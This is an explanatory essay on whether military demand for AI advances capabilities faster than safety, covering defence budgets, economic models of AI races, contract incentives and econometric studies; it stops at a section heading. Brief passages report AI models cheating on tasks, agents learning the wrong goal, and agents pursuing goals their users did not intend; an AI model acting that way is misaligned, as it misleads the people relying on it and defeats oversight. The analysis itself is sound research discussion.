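# Will Military Demand Speed Up AI Capabilities Faster Than AI Safety?

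## What the question asks and how it can be answered

Military demand for artificial intelligence (AI) means defence spending on AI research and products, together with the contract terms and rivalry between states that come with it. This spending already pays for many kinds of system. Maven, a US project begun in 2017, finds objects in imagery and video so that analysts know where to look. Other systems recognise targets or work as agents, which carry out tasks on their own. The US Department of Defense (also called the Department of War since September 2025) had counted 378 uses of AI by February 2026, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress.

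Military demand could push AI development toward both capability and safety. An army wants weapons that outperform the enemy's, which is a reason to expect it to push for more capable AI. It also wants weapons that don't fire on its own side, which is a reason to expect it to pay for dependability. Which effect is larger depends a good deal on what one counts as safety.

### Capabilities, reliability and safety

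An AI system's capabilities are what it can do, usually measured by the difficulty and variety of the tasks it completes. Drone software that marks vehicles in a camera feed as possible targets gains capability when it learns to tell a tank from a self-propelled gun, or to spot either one from twice as far away. A general-purpose language model, which powers chatbots and coding tools, gains capability when it can complete a programming task that it couldn't before.

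Reliability engineering is the work of making a system perform its intended task without failure under stated conditions. For the drone, engineers list the conditions it will meet, such as dusk, snow or a dirty lens, and improve the system until its error rate is acceptably low in each. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the science, includes this failure among its examples, noting that image systems misclassify images when the lighting or surroundings change.

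Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, provide the best evidence that language models can become much more capable without becoming much more reliable. They gave 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic the same tasks five times, reworded the instructions, and deliberately broke some of the tools. One of their measures scores a model's consistency on a task as (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of runs in which the model succeeds. A model that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five, because in both cases a user can tell in advance what will happen. A model that succeeds in four of the five scores only 0.36. Over 24 months of releases, the models became much more accurate, but their overall reliability improved only a little, with moderate gains on a set of customer-service tasks and hardly any on a broader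 set that involved web browsing and handling files.

Safety research is work to understand and prevent harmful behaviour by AI systems, including the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend. Rabanser and colleagues point out that even a reliable agent, one that is consistent, robust and well calibrated, can pursue goals at odds with what its user wants. The security startup Gray Swan tests language models for one version of this problem, cheating on ordinary tasks. In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, Gemini 4 Neon, a Google DeepMind model released in November 2026, cheated in an average of 8.0% of runs across 25 scenarios.

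The drone example is harder, because a program that only labels pictures barely has goals, but it can still learn the wrong lesson. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot. Similarly, a target recogniser whose training pictures always showed military trucks beside trenches might learn to look for trenches, and it would pass every trial with a trench in it. Safety researchers would try to find out what the network has actually learned, which matters more once the same software also chooses where to fly and what to follow.

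US policy now makes a similar distinction. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) defines reliability as performing as required, without failure, under given conditions, and steerability as the ability to shape a system's internal behaviour towards a given set of objectives.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* uses a broader definition of safety research. It divides the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy and reliable systems, and controlling systems, so it includes reliability work. By that definition, armed forces fund much more safety research than they do by the narrower one. This difference in definitions is probably the largest source of misunderstanding between people who discuss the subject.

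Safety progress is also hard to measure, because some safety tests largely track general capability. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined a dozen standard capability tests into a single score for each of 26 chat models, then checked how closely the models' safety results followed that score. Many of the safety tests followed it closely. MT-Bench, which rates how well a model's answers match human preferences and which researchers had used as a test of alignment, had a correlation of 78.7% with general capability. (The paper counts anything under 40% as low.) The models are old now, but the problem remains. A programme that only makes models more capable can also raise some "safety" scores, and whoever funds it can then claim credit for improving both.

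### Four routes of influence

Armed forces influence AI most directly by funding research through grants and contracts for universities, companies and government laboratories. The sponsor picks the problem, so if it asks for work on detecting hidden flaws in neural networks, someone who might otherwise have worked on something else will do it.

When the military buys finished products instead, the promise of a large order gives firms a reason to spend their own money on winning it. In *Reagan's Innovation Dividend?*, Draca (2013) looked for this effect in the patents and research of listed US companies between 1966 and 2003. What firms develop depends on how the buyer chooses a winner, so if a contest rewards detection range, they will develop products with longer range.

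Contract terms and standards can change a product even when they bring the supplier little extra money. A buyer may demand test results before it pays, and a supplier that builds testing tools to meet that demand may also use them for its civilian customers. Contract terms can also remove safeguards. According to GAO, the Pentagon's January 2026 AI strategy calls for models without usage-policy limits that might restrict lawful military applications.

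Military demand can also fuel rivalry, when one state's purchases alarm another and prompt it to spend more. Civilian ministries and investors may join in. This spending may not always make the most advanced AI more capable. Chatham House's *How a surge in defence and dual-use technology investment* (2026) argues that fear of foreign dependence is leading more countries to seek domestic alternatives, even ones that do not always perform at the cutting edge. Some of the money would then go toward catching up with existing systems. Even then, rivalry could harm safety by making each side reluctant to wait for its tests to finish.

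### The stages of a defence budget

The United States sorts its spending on military research, development, test and evaluation into eight numbered categories, listed in the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). The right-hand column below gives hypothetical examples of what each category might pay for in the case of the drone.

| Code | Category | What it might pay for |
|---|---|---|
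| 6.1 | Basic research | Study of how neural networks represent shapes |
| 6.2 | Applied research | Methods for recognising vehicles in thermal images |
| 6.3 | Advanced technology development | A trial of those methods on an experimental drone |
| 6.4 | Advanced component development and prototypes | A prototype recogniser for a planned drone |
| 6.5 | System development and demonstration | Engineering of the version that troops will use |
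| 6.6 | Management support | Running and supporting the work in the other categories |
| 6.7 | Operational system development | Upgrades to drones already in service |
| 6.8 | Software and digital technology pilot programmes | Buying, maintaining and modernising the software |

Procurement, the purchase of the drones themselves, comes after development and has its own funding.

The Pentagon classes codes 6.1 to 6.3 as science and technology, the work that builds knowledge for future systems. They received $18.9 billion in the 2025 financial year, or 13% of the main research accounts. Upgrades to systems in service or close to full production (6.7) took $51.8 billion, or 37%. Most "defence research" is therefore not research in the academic sense, and a large total is a poor guide to how much new science the money buys.

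The codes sort work by stage, from the laboratory to the field, and do not separate capabilities from reliability or safety. Basic research on making a network recognise more objects and basic research on why it fails both belong in 6.1, and a prototype in 6.4 may be a longer-ranged sensor or a better fail-safe. Telling them apart requires reading the descriptions of individual programmes, and some programmes are classified.

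### What the money adds

Suppose a defence ministry gives a company $10 million for research on image recognition, and the company responds by spending an extra $5 million of its own. This is an example of what economists call crowding in, where public research money causes private firms to spend more of their own money on research. If the company instead cuts its own research budget by $4 million because the ministry is paying for work the company had already planned, that is crowding out. Crowding out can also happen without budget cuts. When researchers are scarce, the ministry's money may mostly raise their pay, so total spending rises but the amount of research barely increases.

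Additionality is the part of an outcome that would not have happened without the spending. In dollars of research, it is $15 million in the crowding-in case and $6 million where the company cuts back. A spillover is a benefit that reaches people or firms other than those who paid for the research. For example, a hospital might adopt a method that a drone programme developed for testing image software. Capabilities can spill over too, so a military programme might spend nearly all its money on safety and still speed up civilian capabilities if its researchers learn how to train better models along the way.

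The present differs most from the past in additionality, meaning how far military demand leads to work that would not otherwise have happened. Private firms build today's frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and sell them to a civilian market that spends far more than the military. In early computing, armed forces paid for much of the work and bought many of the first machines. When a defence ministry now buys access to a language model, the developer would most likely have trained that model anyway. The ministry has more influence where it is the only likely customer, as with software that recognises tanks in thermal images. It may also have more influence in safety research that no commercial buyer has asked for, since a modest sum can be a large share of a small field's funding.

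### Three meanings of "faster"

Invented figures show why the word "faster" must be used carefully. Suppose the world spends $10 billion a year on the capabilities of some kind of AI system and $100 million on its safety. Defence ministries then add $1 billion for capabilities and $50 million for safety.

In absolute terms capabilities gain far more, by a factor of 20. In proportional terms safety is ahead, with a rise of 50% against 10%. Both statements are true, and an advocate on either side could quote one of them without lying. (Money is also a rough stand-in for progress. Half as much money again need not bring half as much progress again, and the two kinds of work have no common unit in which to compare results.)

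One can also ask whether the safety work is ready when the capability enters service. If troops receive a system in 2028, but researchers cannot show until 2030 whether it has learned to look for the wrong thing, the safety work came too late, however fast its budget grew. Conversely, defence spending may favour capabilities on both money measures, yet the safety work may still be done in time because a strict buyer refuses to field the system until the evidence is in.

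Ren and colleagues use "differential safety progress" for technical improvements that disproportionately improve a system's safety relative to its other properties, which is close to the proportional reading. Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, focus on the relative timing of technologies, so that the ones that reduce risk arrive soon enough to help. For a particular weapon, readiness seems the right test, because a growth rate does little to help a commander decide whether to switch the weapon on. The case for the proportional reading is stronger for frontier models, because the concern there is where the whole field is heading over years.

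### What each kind of evidence can settle

Economic theory can predict the direction of an effect and what would reverse it. For example, it can predict that a buyer who pays for measurable performance will get less of whatever is hard to measure. It cannot predict how large the effect is in AI, and slightly different assumptions often reverse the predicted direction.

Statistics can estimate the size of military spending's effects, but governments don't hand out research money at random. If they favour industries that are already growing, private research will rise after a grant whether or not the grant caused it. Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen (2025), in *The Intellectual Spoils of War?*, deal with this by using predicted changes in defence research spending, which they argue have little to do with the prospects of any one industry. Their data cover industries in the rich countries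 of the OECD and individual French firms, and their outcomes are private research spending and productivity. Neither measures whether the resulting products were safe. Secrecy is another obstacle, and *The Diffusion of Military Technology* (2017) gives it as one reason economists have studied the mechanisms of military influence so little.

Case histories let researchers follow a technology from the first contract to the civilian product and see who paid and who objected. Choosing the cases is difficult, because the usual list of successes has no matching list of technologies that would have arrived just as soon without a war. That usual list, repeated in an article on the economics site VoxEU, includes jet engines, computers, radar, nuclear power, semiconductors, GPS and the internet. Mowery (2010), in *Military R&D and Innovation*, adds that the literature mostly covers the United States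 after 1945, with very little comparison between countries, and that the channels of military influence have changed over time. A lesson from radar may therefore not apply to a language model that a company trained for office workers.

Budgets are good evidence of what a government meant to pay for, at least outside the classified lines. But they don't show what the money produced, and a programme called "trustworthy AI" may lead to a useful test or only to reports.

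Audits show more of what happens in practice. GAO examined whether the Pentagon's AI office was carrying out its own policy on responsible AI, found problems with collaboration and staffing, and recommended that the office define who does what and fix its workforce gaps. This is solid evidence about the organisation, but someone still has to test a particular recogniser to learn whether it relies on the truck or the trench.

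## What economic theory predicts

Economists have long studied how customers influence what inventors work on, and most of that theory also applies when the customer is an army. It predicts fairly clearly that military demand will advance AI capabilities. Its prediction for safety depends heavily on who gets hurt when a system fails and whether the buyer can tell a safe system from an unsafe one.

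### How a large buyer directs research

The theory of directed technical change holds that research goes toward the technologies that are most profitable to develop. *Directed Technical Change* (Acemoglu, 2002) describes two forces that determine which technologies firms develop. The price effect encourages inventions that use scarce resources, and the market size effect encourages inventions that use abundant ones. Acemoglu's 2016 lectures, *Directed Technological Change*, explain that a technology is more profitable to develop when its products sell at higher prices or to a larger market.

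A large buyer enlarges the market for whatever it wants. Suppose a firm could develop a vehicle recogniser with twice the range or one that works in falling snow. Each would cost $5 million to develop and bring in $4 million from civilian customers, so the firm develops neither. Then an army offers an order that adds $3 million to the income from the longer-range version. The firm builds that one, and its engineers spend the next two years on range instead of snow, even if the army has no objection to the snow version.

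The price effect can work in the opposite direction. An army with plenty of long-range sensors that don't work in winter should pay a lot for one that does. In Acemoglu's theory, the balance depends on how easily one resource can substitute for another, and something similar probably holds for weapons. If extra range can make up for poor reliability, firms will keep working on range. If it can't, reliability becomes scarce and buyers pay for it.

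### Harm to people outside the deal

Profit-driven research will neglect harms to people other than the buyer or seller, which economists call externalities. *Distorted Innovation* (Acemoglu, 2023) shows that externalities can systematically distort the direction of innovation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues similarly that AI companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace.

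This doesn't happen in every dangerous industry. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) contrasts AI developers with drug makers, which must test their products extensively before selling them, face liability, and serve doctors and patients who strongly prefer medicines with a proven record. AI developers face much less of this pressure, partly because customers struggle to judge how safe an AI system is.

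Economic theory predicts that an army will pay more willingly for reliability that its own troops depend on than for safety research that mostly protects others. If a target-recognition system mistakes one of the army's own tanks for an enemy's, the army loses a crew. If it mistakes a bus for a troop carrier, most of the dead are outsiders, and the army may face legal and political consequences, but these are usually less serious for it than losing a crew. A general-purpose agent that pursues goals nobody intended could also harm people in countries that had no part in buying it. A defence ministry answers to a whole country, so it has more reason than a company to consider harm to all its citizens, but it has much less reason to consider harm to foreigners.

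### Paying for what the buyer can measure

Even a buyer that cares about safety may end up paying for something else. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an employer who hires a worker for several tasks but can measure only some of them. One of its examples is paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics worried that teachers would drill the tested skills and neglect curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

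In the model, the worker divides effort between a measured task and an unmeasured one. The buyer chooses how much to pay per unit of measured results. The best rate depends on this quantity:

*B*₁ − *kB*₂

*B*₁ is what a little more effort on the measured task is worth to the buyer, *B*₂ is the same for the unmeasured task, and *k* is how much unmeasured effort each extra unit of measured effort displaces. (The full formula also reduces the rate when measurement is noisy and the worker dislikes risk.)

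Suppose an extra unit of effort on range is worth $10 to an army, and an extra unit of care over what the network has learned is worth $8. If each unit of effort on range displaces half a unit of care (*k* = 0.5), the army should reward range as though it were worth only $6. If it displaces one and a half units (*k* = 1.5), the net value is −$2, and the army shouldn't reward range at all. When work on one task makes the other easier, *k* is negative. At *k* = −0.5, the army should reward range as though it were worth $14, because each unit of effort on range also adds half a unit of care.

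Holmstrom and Milgrom also consider a building contractor whose care can't be measured, though the job is worthless without it. The best contract in that case pays a fixed fee with no bonus for speed, even if the homeowner badly wants the work done on time. Commercial builders often accept penalties for finishing late, and Holmstrom and Milgrom think this is because commercial buyers can specify and check quality.

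Defence ministries can check some aspects of quality. Detection range is easy to measure, and so are error rates in snow or dusk, given enough trials. It is much harder to establish whether the network has learned to look for trucks or for trenches. A ministry that pays by results can therefore expect plenty of capability, decent reliability if it tests for it, and very little of the safety that trials can't measure. It could partly avoid this by giving the hard-to-measure work to a different contractor on a fixed fee, since Holmstrom and Milgrom find that a buyer should put easily measured tasks in one job and the rest in another.

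### Racing to be first

Rivalry makes this worse, because an army wants to be ahead of its rivals as well as good. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) models a state's security as its own AI capability minus its rival's, with the rival's multiplied by a measure of how intense the rivalry is. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people.) If safety work slows a state down, pausing for safety makes it less secure whenever its rival keeps going. Each state therefore cuts safety to the minimum it can get away with.

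*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models how much safety *n* teams would give up in a race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and *μ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (total safety). The team with the highest *c* − *s* wins. Its AI works with probability *s* and causes a disaster with probability 1 − *s*.

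Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, each losing team gets 1 − *e*, where *e* is the level of enmity. At *e* = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

If nobody knows anyone's capability, including their own, every team picks the same safety level *s* and has a 1/*n* chance of winning. If one team then cuts its safety by a tiny amount *ε*, its chance of winning rises by *ε*/*μ*. Winning instead of losing is worth *se*, so the team gains *εse*/*μ* on average. But it had a 1/*n* chance of winning anyway, and in that case the cut makes a disaster more likely by *ε*, so it loses *ε*/*n* on average. Teams stop cutting when the gain equals the loss, which happens at *s* = *μ*/(*en*), or at full safety if that number is above 1.

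With *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1, both teams in a two-team race choose full safety, but teams in a five-team race choose *s* = 0.4, which means a 60% chance of disaster. Each of the five has only a one-in-five chance of being the team whose AI fails, so it gives up less by being careless. Halving enmity to *e* = 0.5 lowers the risk with five teams to 20%.

Armstrong and colleagues then give the teams more information. A team that knows only its own capability will take big risks if it is weak, because it probably can't win otherwise. If every team knows every capability, the leader needs only enough speed to stay in front of the runner-up, so it is careful with a big lead and reckless with a small one. Their formulas give these chances of disaster, again with *μ* = 2 and *e* = 1:

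| What teams know | Two teams | Five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 60% |
| Their own capability | 33% | 67% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% |

Surprisingly, more information usually increases the danger. More rivals usually do too, but when teams know only their own capability, and capability matters far more than risk-taking, extra teams make it less likely that a weak and reckless one wins.

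The result about information looks less solid than the others. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model two states racing for a dangerous military technology, where luck can let the weaker programme win. They find that the race is safer when both states' capabilities are public than when each state knows only its own, unless a small lead nearly guarantees victory. States that discover they are far apart compete less hard. One of their examples is the Manhattan Project, where American uncertainty about Germany's progress favoured speed even though the physicist Edward Teller feared that a bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

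### Newer models of the race

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. In the model, giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it raises the chance of disaster only if the number of firms exceeds a critical level. With fewer firms, extra resources can make development safer because each firm can spend more on safety as well as speed (UChicago Harris, 2026). The effect of a defence budget on safety could therefore depend on how many firms are competing.

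*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates two reasons why companies develop AI too fast: each wants the prize for arriving first, and each bears only part of the danger it creates. The model covers the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. If all three followed the same rule on how much computing goes to research, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would fall to 4.1%.

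Gan also models a requirement that every company use a quarter of its computing for safety, five times the assumed normal share. This lowers the risk only to 53.6%. The figures are illustrative, and the 75% comes from another group's scenario, so they aren't forecasts. But they show how a safety budget can grow a lot and still not offset the risk from moving fast. If military rivalry increases the reward for being first, funding some safety research may not make up for it.

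Racing isn't inevitable in these models, though. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that see each other's progress and can speed up or pause at any time. They share a risk of disaster whenever the leader gets ahead of safety knowledge. The firms race if this risk is low, but if it is high enough, racing is no longer an equilibrium and selfish firms will hold back. Holding back is harder when firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival reacts. Military projects are usually secret, so they are likely to face this problem. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) finds that competition can even cause delay, because a firm may wait for its rivals to run the risky experiments.

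There is a little evidence on whether real people behave like this. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between a safe move, which advanced them one step in a race, and an unsafe move, which advanced them one and a half. Unsafe moves also paid more, but they raised the player's own chance of a setback after winning or tying. The results supported neither main hypothesis. Raising the maximum risk from 60% to 90% made no significant difference, and people's attitudes to risk didn't predict their choices.

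The researchers then looked for other patterns among the 338 participants and found that people were more likely to play unsafe after their opponent had. The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. Players who were ahead took fewer risks, but this was statistically significant in only one of the two fullest versions of the analysis. The experiment also didn't include a shared disaster, which is the main worry with AI. It provides decent evidence that people copy a rival's recklessness, but little evidence for anything else.

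### When safer technology leads to more risk

If safety research succeeds, people may respond by taking more risk, as some drivers did when cars became safer. This response, which economists call risk compensation, can offset some or all of the benefit.

*Notes on risk compensation*, an essay posted online, shows how more safety work can increase the risk of catastrophe even when a developer has no rival. In one version of its model, a developer chooses how much capability *C* to deploy. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is *e*^(−*C*/*S*), where *S* is the amount of safety work and *e* here is the mathematical constant, about 2.72. If the developer avoids catastrophe, its payoff is *C* + *k*, where *k* is the value of life without the technology. Its best choice is *C* = *S* − *k*, or nothing if *S* is below *k*. If *k* = 1, a developer with one unit of safety work deploys nothing, so there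 is no risk. With two units, it deploys one unit of capability and has a 61% chance of avoiding catastrophe. With four, it deploys three, and the chance falls to 47%.

This must eventually end if capability stops being useful at some point. If *C* can't usefully exceed 3, then eight units of safety work raise the chance of survival to 69%, and thirty raise it to 90%. Aircraft probably followed this path. Hardly anyone would fly if planes crashed as often as the first prototypes, so early safety improvements led to more flights and more crashes. Added risk-taking offset much less of the later improvements, since flying recklessly would save passengers only a little time and money.

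Competition usually makes the problem worse. Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* describes a model in which companies respond to a safety breakthrough by building riskier and more capable systems, until the benefit is gone. In this model, the breakthrough helps most when companies were already reckless, because their performance is already at its limit and they can't trade the extra safety for more of it.

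Suppose an army keeps an unreliable target-recognition system on the test range, where it harms no one. Engineers then halve its error rate, and the army starts using it near towns. The system now makes fewer mistakes per flight but more overall. The army may be right to think it has gained, even though the people in the towns have not.

Risk compensation is only one possible response. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety progress makes restraint easier to sustain, because the leading firm doesn't have to wait as long for safety to catch up. Theory alone can't establish which effect is bigger.

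### Do safety and capability really compete?

Most racing models assume that greater safety reduces speed. Armstrong and colleagues subtract safety from speed, as do Emery-Xu and colleagues. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) uses a more flexible model, in which a parameter sets how much harder safety becomes as performance rises. When that parameter is positive, developers face what the paper calls a safety tax.

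Making AI safer sometimes makes it perform worse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, gives the example of designing AI to reason in a form that people can read, which might make it worse at realistic tasks. But the paper says that some design choices could improve both safety and performance, and that an unsafe agent isn't a desirable product. In a military drone, for example, a fix that lets the recogniser work with a dirty lens makes it more reliable and also helps the drone find more tanks.

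This overlap weakens the racing argument, since a competitor has no reason to skip safety work that helps it win. It also makes such work less useful for offsetting advances in capabilities. *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research* (2022) warns that safety research can advance capabilities by accident, and suggests that researchers report both effects. Ren and colleagues recommend safety work whose benefits wouldn't arrive anyway with bigger models. A hurried buyer is also least likely to notice if this work is missing. So the racing models probably describe this kind of safety research quite well and reliability engineering rather badly.

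Another assumption, that spending can't speed up safety, matters even more for military funding. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, safety advances at a fixed speed whatever the firms do. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) also fixes the rate at which players learn to be safe, and lists this among its limitations. These models therefore can't predict what would happen if a defence ministry funded safety work.

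### Why an army might insist on trust

The case for optimism starts with the fact that a weapon is useless if the people who have it won't use it. Suppose one recogniser has a range of 40 kilometres but commanders trust it enough to use it on only 10% of missions, while another has a range of 20 kilometres and commanders use it on 60%. If value is range times use, the first scores 4 and the second scores 12. An army that understands this will pay for reliability even if no regulator or safety campaigner asks it to.

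Safety can serve the interests of the people who build or use a technology. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* points out that car buyers are unlikely to want a self-driving car unless it is both capable and safe. In an online discussion of Armstrong and colleagues' paper, *AI arms race*, a reader objected that development teams would need to be safe in some respects to be effective in the real world. Biological weapons have a fairly high chance of infecting whoever uses them, which Emery-Xu and colleagues mention as one explanation for why states have used them so rarely.

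An army also has some advantages over an ordinary customer because it can run its own trials, refuse delivery and buy from the same suppliers for decades. A firm that sells it a faulty product therefore has a lot to lose. In the multitask model, such a firm is a contractor whose care is indispensable, and the buyer should be willing to offer weaker rewards for raw performance.

But soldiers can misplace their trust, because they come to trust systems they have seen work. That gives them little protection against a recogniser that has learned to look for trenches instead of its intended targets. Trust also protects users much more than it protects outsiders.

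Urgency also makes militaries accept more risk. An army that is losing will use weapons it would have refused in peacetime, and the Pentagon wrote in its January 2026 strategy that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment. Militaries that distrust a weapon may also limit its use but still develop it. The Soviet Union ran a biological weapons programme even though the weapons endangered their users, and according to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a leak from one of its laboratories caused an anthrax outbreak that killed more than 100 people.

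The firm selling to the army often adapts a general-purpose model that another company built. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) models this arrangement and finds that weak safety rules can backfire if they apply only to the firm adapting the model. It also finds that suitable rules for both firms can improve both safety and performance. An army that makes safety demands only of its direct supplier may therefore get less safety than it hoped for.

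Overall, the trust argument seems strong for reliability engineering and fairly weak for safety research.

### Should defence ministries fund alignment research?

Some people who worry about AI safety want defence ministries to fund alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals their makers intend. They argue that a company sees every dollar or chip it spends on safety as one it can't spend on keeping up with its rivals, whereas a ministry could pay for the work without asking any company to slow down.

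The multitask model supports this, because a separate grant for alignment doesn't have to compete with a bonus for range. Some of the work on racing supports it too. According to UChicago Harris's coverage of *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, a government project designed to put safety first could encourage private competitors to be more careful.

The strongest reason for doubt is probably that outsiders can't easily add safety to a finished system. Software developers learned this about security, and alignment researchers may likewise need to work alongside the people training the models. The grants might also crowd out companies' own safety work, or companies might treat the results as permission to go faster. A ministry would choose the problems, and it might favor research on making models follow orders over research on whether they could harm people abroad. These problems don't make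 the proposal a bad one, but they mean $100 million of grants could buy much less than $100 million of extra safety.

### An example with 100 researchers

In a hypothetical group of 100 AI researchers, 90 work on capabilities, 5 on reliability and 5 on safety research. Military funding pays for 20 more. In one case, the army cares about trust and spreads the new researchers across the three areas. In the other, because of racing, reliability and safety research together get only 1 of the 20.

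| Field | Before | Added if trust matters | Growth | Added if racing wins | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | 90 | 15 | 16.7% | 19 | 21.1% |
| Reliability | 5 | 4.5 | 90% | – | – |
| Safety research | 5 | 0.5 | 10% | – | – |
| Reliability and safety research together | 10 | 5 | 50% | 1 | 10% |

If trust matters, whether military money helps safety more than capabilities depends on the definition of safety. Capabilities grow by 16.7%, while safety grows by 50% if it includes reliability and by 10% if it includes only safety research. If racing outweighs trust, capabilities grow faster than safety even under the broader definition.

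The answer depends on how each field's share of the new researchers compares with its share of the old ones. Reliability and safety research started with 10 of the 100 researchers, so together they need 2 of the 20 new ones to keep pace. If reliability still gets 4.5, safety research needs only about 0.8 of a researcher to grow as fast as capabilities. Moving a third of one person's time from capabilities to safety would close the gap.

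The table also assumes that all 20 researchers are new. If 12 of the 15 capabilities researchers would have done similar work for civilian companies anyway, the military has added only 3, or 3.3%, and safety research grows faster, at 10%. But if one of the original safety researchers leaves for a better-paid military job in capabilities, safety research shrinks from 5 people to 4.5. Economists have tried to measure how common such crowding out is.

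## Statistical studies of defence research spending

To measure crowding out, an economist might check whether firms cut their own research after a government starts paying for some of it. But governments choose whom to fund, so the result can overstate the benefit of grants if they go to growing industries and understate it if they go to declining ones.

Economists have studied defence research spending for decades. In 1984, Frank Lichtenberg published an article on US federal contracts and companies' own research. Moretti and colleagues say the evidence on public research funding in general is still mixed. They trace the worry that the money mostly ends up in researchers' pay to a 1998 article by Austan Goolsbee.

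### Using defence budgets as an experiment

Moretti and colleagues used defence budgets as an instrument, which is something that changes how much public research money an industry receives but is otherwise unrelated to the industry's prospects. Defence budgets mostly follow wars, elections and terrorist attacks. After the attacks of September 2001, for example, US defence research rose from 0.45% of GDP to 0.60% within three years. Such a rise affects industries that always rely heavily on defence money, such as aerospace, much more than those that hardly do, such as textiles.

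Even defence money might go where a government sees commercial promise, so the researchers used predicted rather than actual funding. They multiplied each country's total defence research budget by the share that an industry would normally get. They took that share from the previous year's figures for the United States and France, giving more weight to whichever had patents more like the country's own. If the share for aerospace is 40% and Spain adds $100 million to its defence research budget, predicted funding for Spanish aerospace rises by $40 million, regardless of how Spanish aerospace firms are doing.

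The main dataset covers 26 industries in 26 OECD countries from 1987 to 2009. A 10% increase in government-funded research in these industries led to a 5% to 6% increase in privately funded research the next year. A second dataset follows about 12,500 French firms between 1980 and 2015. A 10% increase in public research funding led these firms to increase their own research spending by only 1.2%, a result on the edge of statistical significance. The industry figure may be larger because a contract for one firm also prompts its rivals to do more research.

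Moretti and colleagues suggest several reasons for crowding in. A contract may pay for a laboratory that the firm can also use for commercial projects, or it may help a firm that can't borrow enough for risky research. Other firms may also learn from the work.

The percentages are easy to misread, because their value in dollars depends on how much private research there was to begin with. The extra private research for each public dollar is roughly:

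0.518 × (private research ÷ public research)

The researchers' preferred estimate is that private research spending rises 0.518% for each 1% rise in public research spending. In US aerospace in 2002, firms spent $5.3 billion of their own on research and the government spent $4.3 billion, so by that estimate each public dollar brought in about 64 cents of private money. At the average spending levels in the OECD data, where private money was a much larger share of the total, the same formula gives $6. For an AI industry that spends $100 of its own on research for every public dollar, it would give $52, which is hard to believe. The estimate is good evidence that defence research money attracted private money in the past, but it is not a reliable way to predict how a Pentagon contract would affect a frontier AI developer's budget.

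One objection is that firms may have been responding to expected orders. After September 2001, an aircraft maker could have raised its research budget only because it expected the Air Force to buy more planes. Moretti and colleagues tested this using two parts of the defence budget unrelated to research, ordinary procurement and military pay. Neither was correlated with private research, although the researchers say they can't completely rule the objection out. The objection also matters less for military demand as a whole, because expected orders are another way for the military to influence research. Draca's study of US companies found that larger defence procurement contracts were associated with more patents and more research.

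Goolsbee's objection is harder to dismiss. In simple correlations, increases in public funding were associated with a large rise in the number of research workers and a smaller rise in their pay, which suggests that firms could find people to hire. But when Moretti and colleagues used their instrument to estimate the causal effect, most of these estimates became too imprecise to settle the matter. The objection is probably stronger in a field where few people have the right skills, since a budget can double in a year but a good machine-learning researcher takes years to train.

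### Effects abroad and on productivity

When one government pays for more research in an industry, such as chemicals, private firms in the same industry in other countries also seem to spend more on their own research. Moretti and colleagues found this effect with most of their measures of how close two countries are, including distance, income and the kinds of technology they patent. Their estimates ranged from a 1.5% to a 9% rise in private research for each 10% rise in foreign public research.

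Private research abroad had either no effect or a negative one. A possible explanation is that governments often pay for more basic work and require researchers to publish it. Another is that foreign firms spend more to keep up, which would be a peaceful form of the rivalry in racing models. The data can't distinguish between these explanations, which have very different implications for AI. Safety results could spread the same way if foreign firms are learning from published work, but firms that are afraid of falling behind will probably spend the money on capabilities.

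The researchers then looked at total factor productivity, which is how much an industry produces from given amounts of labour and capital. They estimate that a permanent rise in defence research of one percentage point of an industry's output (measured as value added) would raise annual productivity growth from 0.98% to 1.06%. The gain is modest for such a large increase, as the US average in their data was only about half a percent. They estimate that the American build-up after September 2001 added 0.005 percentage points to annual productivity growth. They couldn't confirm the effect in the French data because the instrument was too weak, so the causal evidence on productivity comes from the industry figures alone.

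### Wartime contracts and the direction of invention

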